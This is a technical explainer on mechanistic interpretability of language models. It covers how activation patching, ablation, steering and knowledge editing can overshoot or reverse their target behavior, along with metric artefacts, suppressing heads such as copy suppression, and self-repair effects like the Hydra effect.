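# When interventions on language models overshoot or reverse the behavior they target

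## Four kinds of intervention, and what counts as overshoot or reversal

Language models are neural networks that predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a model arrives at a prediction, often by changing something inside it and observing the output. They treat the result as a causal test. If a component produces a behavior, removing the component should weaken the behavior, and copying the component's state into a run without the behavior should restore the behavior. Developers use some of the same changes to control models, for instance to make a model refuse more often or to replace an outdated fact.

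An intervention does not always change the output as the explanation predicts. An overshoot pushes a behavior further than the model ever takes it without intervention, and a reversal pushes it in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Both have several different causes, and some apparent overshoots and reversals result only from how the researcher computed the score.

### How a transformer adds up its output

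Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one position at a time. Heads and MLPs read the residual stream and add their own output vectors to it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the step for one layer, omitting normalization, as

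$$r_{\ell+1}(t) = r_\ell(t) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_\ell)_t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r_\ell(t))$$

where $r_\ell(t)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. After the last layer the model turns the stream into a logit, an unnormalized score, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Nothing in this sum forces the added vectors to point the same way. One head can raise the score of the right answer while another lowers it, and later components read whatever total reaches them.

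An activation is the set of numbers the model computes at one internal location while processing an input. Patching, ablation and steering all change activations but not the model's weights.

*Activation patching* needs two matched inputs, a clean one that shows the behavior and a corrupted one that does not. The researcher runs the model on both, then repeats the corrupted run while overwriting one activation with its value from the clean run. If the behavior returns, that activation carried information the corrupted run lacked. The researcher can also copy an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one to find out what breaks the behavior. Either way, the test detects only what differs between the inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the pair "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark but keeps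 the language and the form of the sentence fixed.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. Zero is an arbitrary choice, because later components may rely on the usual average as a constant offset. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results with zeros and switched to averages. Averaging a head's output over many sentences preserves the information that it outputs some name and removes only which name it is.

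*Steering* changes an activation $h$ to $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a fixed vector and the researcher chooses the strength $\alpha$. The vector $v$ is often the average activation on texts that show a trait minus the average on texts that do not. Steering adds the same $\alpha v$ for every input, regardless of the model's prior state.

*Knowledge editing* alters a model's weights to change one stored fact. For example, a researcher might edit a model so that it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". The change stays in place for every later input, including inputs about unrelated facts.

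### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence on overshoot and reversal comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues studied the task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Over 100,000 such sentences its logit difference averaged 3.56, and it preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They traced the behavior to a circuit, a subset of components that together produce it, of 26 heads. Later sections return to these groups (head 9.6 means layer 9, head 6):

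- Name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.
- Negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to names but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the score of the right answer.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the repeated subject.
- Backup name movers, eight heads in all, take over the copying when a researcher ablates the name movers, an example of self-repair.

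The remaining heads in the circuit (duplicate token, induction and previous token heads) detect that "John" has already appeared and where.

### The recovery score

Patching experiments usually report how much of the gap between the two runs a patch closes. With $m$ for the logit difference, the recovery score is

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

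Suppose the clean run has a logit difference of 4 and the corrupted run −1, a gap of 5. A patch that leaves the corrupted run unchanged has R = 0, and one that raises it to 4 has R = 1. If the patched run reaches 5.2, then R = 6.2/5 = 1.24, an overshoot. If it drops to −2, then R = −1/5 = −0.2, a reversal. When the patch copies from the corrupted run into the clean one, the same formula gives 1 for a patch with no effect, 0 for a complete one, and a value below 0 for an overshoot.

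Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the score as typically lying between 0 and 1. Zhao notes that it can fall outside that range and reads such values as a sign that the patched site interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the computation. But purely additive effects can also produce them. For example, if one component contributes +6.2 to the gap and another contributes −1.2, the total gap is 5, so restoring only the first component gives a score of 6.2/5 = 1.24.

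### What to measure against

A score of 1.24 is an overshoot because a score of 1 already matches the clean run. The other interventions have no clean run for comparison, so each needs its own reference.

| Intervention | Reference | Overshoot | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching (clean into corrupted) | The clean run, counting from the corrupted run | R above 1 | R below 0 |
| Ablation | The intact model | A circuit shows more of the behavior alone than the whole model does | Removing a component that should support the behavior strengthens it |
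| Steering | The unsteered model and the intended sign | The behavior passes the level the researcher aimed for | The behavior moves against the intended sign |
| Knowledge editing | The model's confidence in facts nobody edited | The new fact gets far more confidence than ordinary facts do | The edit makes the old answer more likely |

Researchers often test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference under this test, a slight shortfall. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applied a similar test to garden-path sentences, whose openings invite a wrong parse. On a scale where 1 would match the full model, the circuit for one sentence type scored 0.20 and the circuit for another scored 3.48. Reporting only that both circuits "recovered" some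 of the behavior would hide the fact that the second behaves quite unlike the model it is supposed to explain.

Patching has produced reversals in a setting closer to safety work. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, trained add-on modules that let a fine-tuned model report whether fine-tuning had made it safer or riskier. They then copied in activations from a donor model whose safety had shifted the other way and measured how far the report moved toward the donor's. When they copied only the part of the activation that fine-tuning had added, the standard module's effects were small and some were negative, meaning that the report moved away from the donor's.

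A number above 1 means overshoot only if 1 means a full effect, which the formula alone does not guarantee. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how models pick the largest of several numbers. The scored answer is not always an answer to the clean prompt, so the clean run's own score can be negative. The paper uses the denominator as a common scale and warns that 1 does not mean a full effect.

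### Measurement artefacts to rule out first

R can indicate an overshoot or a reversal merely because its denominator, the clean score minus the corrupted score, is close to zero. In an invented example, a patch adds exactly 1 to the logit difference on each of two prompts. On the first prompt, the clean run scores 4 and the corrupted run scores −1, so R = 1/5 = 0.2. On the second, they score 0.6 and 0.5, so R = 1/0.1 = 10. If the clean run on the second prompt had scored 0.4 instead, R would be 1/(−0.1) = −10.

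Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, ran into this problem in a model that predicts numbers from tables. Replacing input features with random noise raised some predictions and lowered others, leaving an average gap of only about −0.05. Single heads could then appear to recover a large share of the gap, but the peaks changed with the random seed, and a sample-by-sample check found no consistent restoration. Shifting the features by a constant gave a larger gap of −1.81. Two heads still had recovery scores of −25.5% and −18.5%, so a tiny average gap does not explain those reversals. In another test, ablation lowered the prediction from 4.117 to −0.32, an effect of 108%. The team attributed this figure to the change of sign, not to an unusually strong effect. That seems right, since predictions can fall below zero and 100% is therefore not a limit.

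Filtering is the simplest remedy. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops pairs with small gaps before scoring, keeping 229 of 256 in one task. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies models that read values off bar charts, leaves R unclipped and confirms that no gap was smaller than one millionth. That check is weak, because a gap of 0.01 passes it and still multiplies every effect by 100. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ratio in its main results. Its models judge whether two texts share an author, and it tests whether the patched model still ranks the true match above the false one. Ranking avoids the inflated percentages but discards the size of the effect, so it cannot reveal an overshoot.

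The order of averaging and dividing also affects the result. For the two invented prompts, the mean of the ratios is (0.2 + 10)/2 = 5.1, a large overshoot. The mean effect divided by the mean gap is 1/2.55 ≈ 0.39, a partial recovery. Dividing last keeps one near-zero gap from dominating the result. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this choice changes a circuit's score, and that the score on a single prompt can reach tens of thousands of percent. Averaging the ratios distorts the result less when gaps are wide, as in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, where they average 10 to 13 logits.

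Averages can also hide overshoot. If a patch scores 1.5 on half the inputs and −0.5 on the other half, the mean is 0.5, which makes the component look partly responsible for the behavior. The overshoot shows up only in the spread of scores across inputs. Miller and colleagues found averages that hid both very high and negative scores in this way.

Measures with a ceiling can hide overshoot. In the earlier example, the logit difference was 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 5.2 in the patched run. If the two candidate answers share all the probability, the right answer gets 98.2%, 26.9% and 99.5% respectively. R computed from these probabilities is 1.02 instead of 1.24, so the overshoot almost disappears. Accuracy doesn't show it at all, because the clean and patched runs both choose the right answer.

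Probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide a component's negative effect. In one of Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments, the corrupted run gave the right name an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as harmful only if patching it lowered the probability by at least about 0.027. Patching negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, so they detected this head using logit difference but not using probability. When they corrupted the sentence more heavily, the probability fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither negative name mover using probability.

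*Beyond Patching* (2026) reports the difference between two answers' probabilities alongside the logit difference because it is more directly comparable across prompts. But the probability difference is limited to the range from −1 to 1, which compresses any overshoot. KL divergence instead compares the model's whole output distribution before and after the intervention. It is never negative, which *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites as an advantage, whereas a circuit's logit difference can be higher or lower than the full model's. An overshoot and a shortfall therefore both appear as errors, and KL divergence does not distinguish between them.

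Heimersheim and Nanda describe a separate weakness of logit difference. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a higher logit, so a patch that damages the model and flattens its output will raise the score. In the running example, making the two names' logits equal moves the difference from −1 to 0, which gives R = 0.2 even though the patch has restored nothing. They suggest checking the logits of the two answers separately.

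Finally, many experiments score only the first token of an answer. Suppose the clean answer is 83, the corrupted answer is 57, and the model writes each digit as its own token. If a patched model writes 87, it has mixed the two answers, but a first-token score counts this as a full success. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* reports such mixed answers after patches that copied the whole activation at one position, and it scores its ablations on the full number instead. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* adds up the log probabilities of every token in the answer. Yoshida and colleagues compared the first tokens of "safer" and "riskier" after fixing the opening words "I became slightly". This isolates the choice between the two words, but it can't detect whether a patch would have led the model to report no change.

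## Components that work against the behavior

Some components lower the score of the right answer even in the intact model. Removing one of them can raise the score above its intact level, and a proposed circuit that leaves them all out can outperform the full model. This is the simplest cause of overshoot, and it doesn't require the rest of the model to react to the intervention.

### Negative name movers

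Wang and colleagues found the two negative name movers of GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10, with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component sends to a chosen later component. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. This sharply lowered the logit difference for name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 and sharply raised it for 10.7 and 11.10.

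Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a single name, and counted how often that name was among the five highest logits. The name movers scored above 95%. The negative name movers scored 98% when the sign of their output was flipped, compared with 12% for an average head. A negative name mover is therefore a copying head with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge, because confident mistakes produce a high loss in training.

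### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of IOI sentences. They found that it mostly does one thing, in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love" again.
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

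The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 95.7% of tokens, when the model is predicting the token, the head's strongest match is an earlier copy of it. When the researchers deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, what remained reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output. They could not say exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

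Lowering the score of a token the model currently predicts can reduce the training loss, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct next token. In an invented example, copying heads raise a repeated word's score to 4 logits above that of the only other candidate, but the repeated word is correct only 80% of the time. A suppressing head reduces the gap to 1.4 logits, which lowers the average loss.

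| | Probability of the repeated word | Loss when it is correct | Loss when it is wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without suppression | 98.2% | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.82 |
| With suppression | 80.2% | 0.22 | 1.62 | 0.50 |

Head 10.7 raises the loss in four cases out of five but still lowers the average loss. In the IOI task, the copied name is nearly always the right one, so almost all the sentences are cases in which the head does harm. A researcher who saw only those sentences would conclude that the model performs better without the head.

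Consistent with this, removing the head's direct effect on the output turned GPT-2 small from overconfident overall to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues caution that the calibration benefit might be a side effect. The head could instead have formed to correct crude copying by earlier layers. It could also offset a bias towards repeating the current token, which arises in models that use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output.

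*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compares the effects of components early and late in training, using saved checkpoints. The test sentences repeat a name, and early in training the logit difference is negative, so the models do worse than chance. At step 1,500 in two GPT-2 models, replacing the first MLP's output with its value on a sentence without the repetition raised the logit difference by 1.12 in one model and 1.47 in the other. Replacing the head that later became the main suppressor did almost nothing. Late in training, the same MLP replacement lowered the logit difference by 4.08 and 4.61, and replacing the suppressing heads lowered it by 1.93 and 1.51.

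Information about repetition therefore worked against the right answer before the suppressing heads were functional, and supported it afterwards. This order fits the theory that suppression develops to correct crude copying. But the suppressing heads in this experiment help the right answer, unlike head 10.7 in IOI, so the evidence for the theory is indirect.

Copy suppression also makes a head's output depend on earlier components, because the head has nothing to suppress if they stop predicting the token. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls components that oppose an earlier signal in proportion to it "counterweights". The next section covers them.

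### Suppression in newer models

The same suppressing component can count as helping or harming a behavior, depending on which answer the researcher scores. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested five attention heads in Gemma 3-12B that suppress the original answer in favor of a new one when the prompt contains a negation. Resetting their outputs to their values on the prompt without the negation shifted the gap between the two answers by 21.4%, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of five heads. The effect stood out less from the random baseline in the smaller Gemma 3-4B, at 29.5% against 12.0%.

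Suppression can also be what the user asked for. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that forbid a model from using a word. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream after each layer to estimate what the model would predict there. The probability of the forbidden word peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the 28-layer model obeyed, but kept rising when it disobeyed.

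In other cases, late layers push a model toward a wrong answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the logit lens to models counting characters. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP lowers the probability of the correct count by about 4 percentage points, the final attention heads by another 9, and the final MLP by another 8. The paper concludes that a few late components can override a correct intermediate answer. The logit lens shows where the probability falls without removing any components, so these figures don't predict how much accuracy would improve if those components were removed.

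*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured opposition much more broadly, by splitting the logit of each predicted token into the contributions of single MLP neurons and single attention channels (one dimension of one head's output). Across 18 models, the negative contributions added up to a median of seven times the net total. At that ratio, a net total of 1 logit consists of positive contributions totaling +8 and negative contributions totaling −7.

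Most of this opposition has little to do with the particular token. Oskin compared pairs of contexts that ended in the same four tokens but led to different predictions, and examined a token that was predicted in one context but not in the other. In GPT-2, in the context where the token was not predicted, the negative contributions to its logit were 0.86 times the positive ones, compared with 0.88 for another plausible token. Removing the eight components that most lowered the first token's logit raised it by 1.6, and the same operation raised the other token's logit by 1.8. He found no circuits dedicated to ruling out a token.

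This result and copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues documented in the same model, can both be right, although they appear to conflict. Oskin examines one channel at a time and reports medians over ordinary predictions. Head 10.7 writes through 64 channels and matters mainly when the model is about to repeat a word. A few specialized suppressors could exist alongside widespread untargeted opposition without changing the median.

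Removing components shrinks the residual stream, and the model's final normalization then inflates all the logits together. The raw logit of the right answer can therefore rise even when the removed components supported that answer. In GPT-2, the effect of removal on raw logits had the opposite sign to the one predicted. Oskin avoids this problem by measuring the gap between the target token's logit and that of its strongest competitor, which stays the same when all logits shift by the same amount.

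### How half a circuit can match the whole model

A hypothetical model has four helpful heads that each add 1.5 to the logit difference and two opposing heads that each subtract 1.5, so its total logit difference is 6 − 3 = 3. In this example, ablated heads contribute nothing, and the remaining heads' outputs stay the same.

| Heads kept in the circuit | Logit difference | Share of the whole model's |
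|---|---|---|
| All six | 3 | 100% |
| Two helpful, none opposing | 3 | 100% |
| Three helpful, none opposing | 4.5 | 150% |
| Four helpful, none opposing | 6 | 200% |
| Two helpful, two opposing | 0 | 0% |

The circuit with two helpful heads matches the model perfectly even though it omits half of the helpful heads and all of the opposing ones. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a researcher may appear to have recovered all of the performance, or more, after finding only half of the positive components, and they call this an unsolved problem. In the last row of the table, adding the two opposing heads drops the score from 100% to 0%, so a search that maximizes the score will exclude them even though they are part of the mechanism.

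In general, let the helpful components contribute $P$ in total and the opposing ones $-Q$. A circuit that keeps a share $s$ of the helpful contribution and none of the opposition scores

$$\frac{sP}{P-Q}$$

which equals 1 when $s = 1 - Q/P$. In the example $Q/P$ is one half, so half of the helpful contribution is enough. At Oskin's median ratio of 8 to 7, an eighth would be enough. Real models do not add up this neatly. When Oskin removed the largest positive contributors from his GPT-2-style model, the target logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components changed what they computed.

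Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head IOI circuit with a naive version that omitted the negative and backup name movers. The naive circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, while the 26-head circuit fell 0.46 short, so the less complete circuit scored better. Its incompleteness became clear when they ablated the same heads from the naive circuit and from the full model, and the full model kept much more of the behavior. An incomplete circuit can therefore score almost perfectly, though this comparison does not isolate the effect of the negative heads because the naive circuit also lacks the backups.

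### Faithfulness above 100%

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for how well a circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behavior. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. Like the recovery score, $f$ equals 1 for an exact match and can exceed it. The garden-path circuit in the previous section scored 3.48 on a scale of this kind. If contributions simply added up, everything outside that circuit would contribute −2.48 times the full model's effect.

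The score also changes with the ablation method, and Miller and colleagues found published circuits highly sensitive to it. One reason is that part of what a component writes is often the same on every input. Suppose a component outside the circuit contributes −2 logits on the task and −1.5 on average. Setting it to zero removes the whole −2, but setting it to its average removes only −0.5. The same circuit therefore scores 1.5 logits higher under zero ablation than under mean ablation. The constant part made up about half of the positive and negative contributions in GPT-2 and a quarter in the Gemma-3 and Qwen models that Oskin tested.

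The choice of replacement values matters less when a researcher removes only a few components. Oskin tried zeros, averages and values from other inputs, and the share of predictions that changed varied by no more than seven percentage points. A faithfulness test ablates nearly the whole model, so small differences in the replacement values add up across thousands of components. MIB makes scores comparable by giving each prompt predetermined counterfactual inputs and taking the values for ablated components from one of them.

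Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used faithfulness for two different purposes, finding the components that improve performance and finding every component that affects it. MIB therefore replaces the single score with two, each calculated over circuits of increasing size, where $k$ is the share of the model's connections in the circuit $C_k$:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

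The circuit performance ratio (CPR) increases with a circuit's performance, even above the full model's. The circuit-model distance (CMD) increases as the circuit's performance departs from the full model's in either direction, so lower is better.

CPR and CMD can rank methods differently, as the six invented heads show. Suppose one method adds all four helpful heads first and then the two opposing ones. Its faithfulness climbs to 2 and falls back to 1. Another method adds two helpful heads and then alternates between opposing and helpful ones, so its faithfulness never exceeds 1. With heads standing in for connections, the first method gets a CPR of 1.17 and a CMD of 0.50, and the second gets 0.67 and 0.33. The first method is better by CPR and the second is better by CMD. The CPR ranking makes sense for a researcher who wants to know what promotes a behavior, but one who wants to explain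 what the model actually does would count a faithfulness of 2 as an error.

Oskin found that keeping a larger set of GPT-2's components sometimes preserved the prediction less often than keeping a smaller set. He attributes this to ablating most of the model, which puts it in states it never reaches normally. A faithfulness curve that falls as the circuit grows therefore does not prove that the added components oppose the behavior.

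### KL divergence as a remedy

Another option is to score a circuit by its KL divergence from the full model. If the model gives token $i$ a probability $p_i$ and the circuit gives it $q_i$, this is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so a circuit can't improve its score by outperforming the model.

However, the penalty is uneven. Suppose the two candidate answers in the invented model share all the probability. The whole model's logit difference of 3 gives the right answer a probability of 95.3%. A circuit with one helpful head has a logit difference of 1.5, which gives a probability of 81.8% and a divergence of 0.082. A circuit with three helpful heads has a logit difference of 4.5, which gives a probability of 98.9% and a divergence of 0.034. Both circuits are 1.5 logits away from the model, but the one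 that overshoots has less than half the divergence of the one that falls short.

KL divergence also fails to show that the circuit with two helpful heads and no opposing ones is incomplete. On this prompt the circuit's output is identical to the model's, so the divergence is zero. The missing heads are detectable only if they affect other tokens or act differently on other prompts. For example, on a prompt where the opposing heads are inactive, the model's logit difference would be 6 and the circuit's would still be 3. The remedy therefore depends on varied prompts as well as the choice of metric.

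The main drawback of KL divergence, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, is that it also measures variation the researcher may not care about. On IOI, GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 49%, and most of the rest goes to tokens other than the two names. A circuit that chooses perfectly between "Mary" and "John" can still have a high divergence because it gives words such as "the" different probabilities than the full model does.

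KL divergence can also miss changes in performance. McDougall and colleagues measured the effect of removing head 10.7's influence on later components. Leaving its connection to head 11.10 intact cut the increase in loss by about half but barely changed KL divergence.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several metrics, since each takes little compute once the model has run, and they trust logit difference most when the metrics disagree. That is reasonable for finding what drives a particular answer. But logit difference alone is not enough to show that a circuit explains the whole behavior, because leaving out the opposing components raises the score. Such a claim also needs a measure that penalizes overshoot, such as CMD or KL divergence, and a separate list of those components.

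## Compensation after a component is removed

The invented circuits in the previous section kept every remaining head's output the same after an ablation. In a real model, later components read the altered residual stream and often write something different. When those changes restore part of the lost behavior, researchers call this self-repair. It makes the removed component look less important than it is. If later components restore more than the ablation removed, the behavior becomes stronger than in the intact model, so removing a component that supports the behavior seems to help it.

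Measuring self-repair takes two numbers. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to a logit while everything else stays fixed. Its ablation effect is the change in that logit when the researcher removes the component and lets all later components recompute. If nothing later responded, the two would be equal in size. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between them:

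$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

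Wang and colleagues found self-repair in the IOI task, where backup name movers took over from the ablated name movers. Such backup heads are hard to find by ablating one head at a time, because each has little effect in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the three name movers, and scores each ranking by the probability that a random backup head ranks above a random non-backup head. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scores 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing, while ranking them by how much that effect grows once the name movers are ablated scores 0.94.

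Heimersheim and Nanda compare a head and its backup to an OR gate, in which either input is enough. If the backup is perfect, copying one head's corrupted activation into the clean run doesn't change the behavior, because the other head still produces it. Copying either head's clean activation into the corrupted run restores the behavior. The direction of the patch therefore determines whether the experiment detects the two heads.

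McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the last-token output of one entire attention layer or MLP at a time with its output on other prompts, a method called resample ablation, and tracked the logit of the intact model's most likely next token.

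McGrath and colleagues expected the ablation effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers that depend on it. For most layers and prompts, the ablation effect was smaller. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the top token's logit by much more than it had before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones.

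In the intact model, late MLPs often lowered the top token's logit, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. They compensated for the ablation by lowering it less. At middle layers, the stronger attention layers and the weaker erasure together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response also grew steadily with the loss. The linear fit was best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance and almost all of the response came from the MLPs. When earlier layers were ablated, later attention layers contributed more of the response.

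Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, might encourage models to develop backups. But Chinchilla also compensates and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that tolerate the failure.

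### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single attention heads in several Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, using up to a million tokens from The Pile, the Pythia models' training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the correct next token. They focused on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was highest, because most heads matter on only a few tokens.

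Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the size of the direct effect did not predict the ablation effect at all. On some tokens, self-repair was far larger than the direct effect, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation" and identified two mechanisms that each produce some of it.

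One of them is the inflation of logits by the final normalization, which the previous section described. It needs no response from any head or MLP. The normalization (LayerNorm) divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length, $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it. A head that strongly predicts the right token tends to write in the same direction as other components, so removing it usually makes $S'$ smaller than $S$. If nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

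$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

The same formula holds for the gap between two logits. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 10 higher than its rival's, and the head contributes 0.5 of that gap. Removing the head reduces the gap to 9.5 before rescaling. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, rescaling raises the gap to 9.69, restoring 0.19 of the lost 0.5. If the ratio is 1.06, the gap becomes 10.07, slightly larger than before the ablation.

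Pythia-160M gives a clean test because its attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so only the normalization comes after a head in the last layer. For one such head, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head had contributed positively to it.

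Across models, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, but Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as only a rough indication. Tiny direct effects produced extreme percentages, so they capped each token's share between 0% and 100% before averaging, which hides overcorrection. They point out that the average could also mean that rescaling outweighs the head's direct effect in about 30% of cases.

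The other mechanism is weaker erasure, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure and trace to individual neurons. Some neurons lower a logit that an earlier head has raised. When that head is removed, they receive less of the input that activates them, so they lower the logit less. A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP, offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

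Which neurons compensate depends on the text. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. They also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final MLP change slightly after an ablation and that most of these changes cancel out.

### How existing opposition can look like repair

Anti-erasure is easiest to see with two invented components. Component A adds $X$ to the logit difference, and a later component B reads A's output and adds $-gX$. Together they contribute $(1-g)X$. When a researcher ablates A, B has nothing left to oppose and contributes 0. The ablation therefore costs $(1-g)X$. A's direct effect was $X$, so the self-repair is $gX$. For $X = 2$:

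| $g$ | B's contribution in the intact model | A and B together | Change when A is ablated | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −1.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.3 | −2.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 | 2.6 |

With $g = 0.7$, ablating A lowers the score by only $0.3X$, which matches the 70% repair in Chinchilla. With $g$ above 1, ablating A strengthens the behavior even though A directly supports it. In the intact model, A and B together were already lowering the score, and ablating A stops both effects, so the rise is not an excessive response to the loss of A.

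A true backup could produce the same measurement. Suppose component C contributes nothing in the intact model and $0.7X$ once A is gone. The net loss from ablating A is again $0.3X$. Weakening A instead of removing it may distinguish the two cases. When A is at half strength, B's opposition also falls by half, while C might contribute nothing until A drops below some threshold. McGrath and colleagues distinguished erasure from self-repair with similar toy models, but they ablated each layer's signal completely, so they could not measure the response to partial removal.

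### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the removal. They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the asserted fact, such as "The Colosseum is in Rome" and "The Colosseum is in Paris". For each model, they kept only the pairs in which the model classified both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. The score was the average logit of words for the right verdict minus the average logit of words for the wrong one.

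In each model, swapping the activations of one or two MLP neurons between the two statements of a pair removed 53% to 57% of the score. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core.

Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on one statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner statement. Their midpoint is $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(a(x) + a(x'))$ and their contrast is $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Replacing the activation with any value $v$ then delivers the dose

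$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

At $\lambda = +1$ the neuron keeps its normal activation. At 0 its activation is midway between its values on the two statements, so it carries no information about which one the model is reading. At −1 it takes its value on the opposite statement, which fully inverts its signal. Ahmad and colleagues treat doses from −1 to +1 as the natural range. A dose of −3 or −5 pushes the neuron past its value on the opposite statement.

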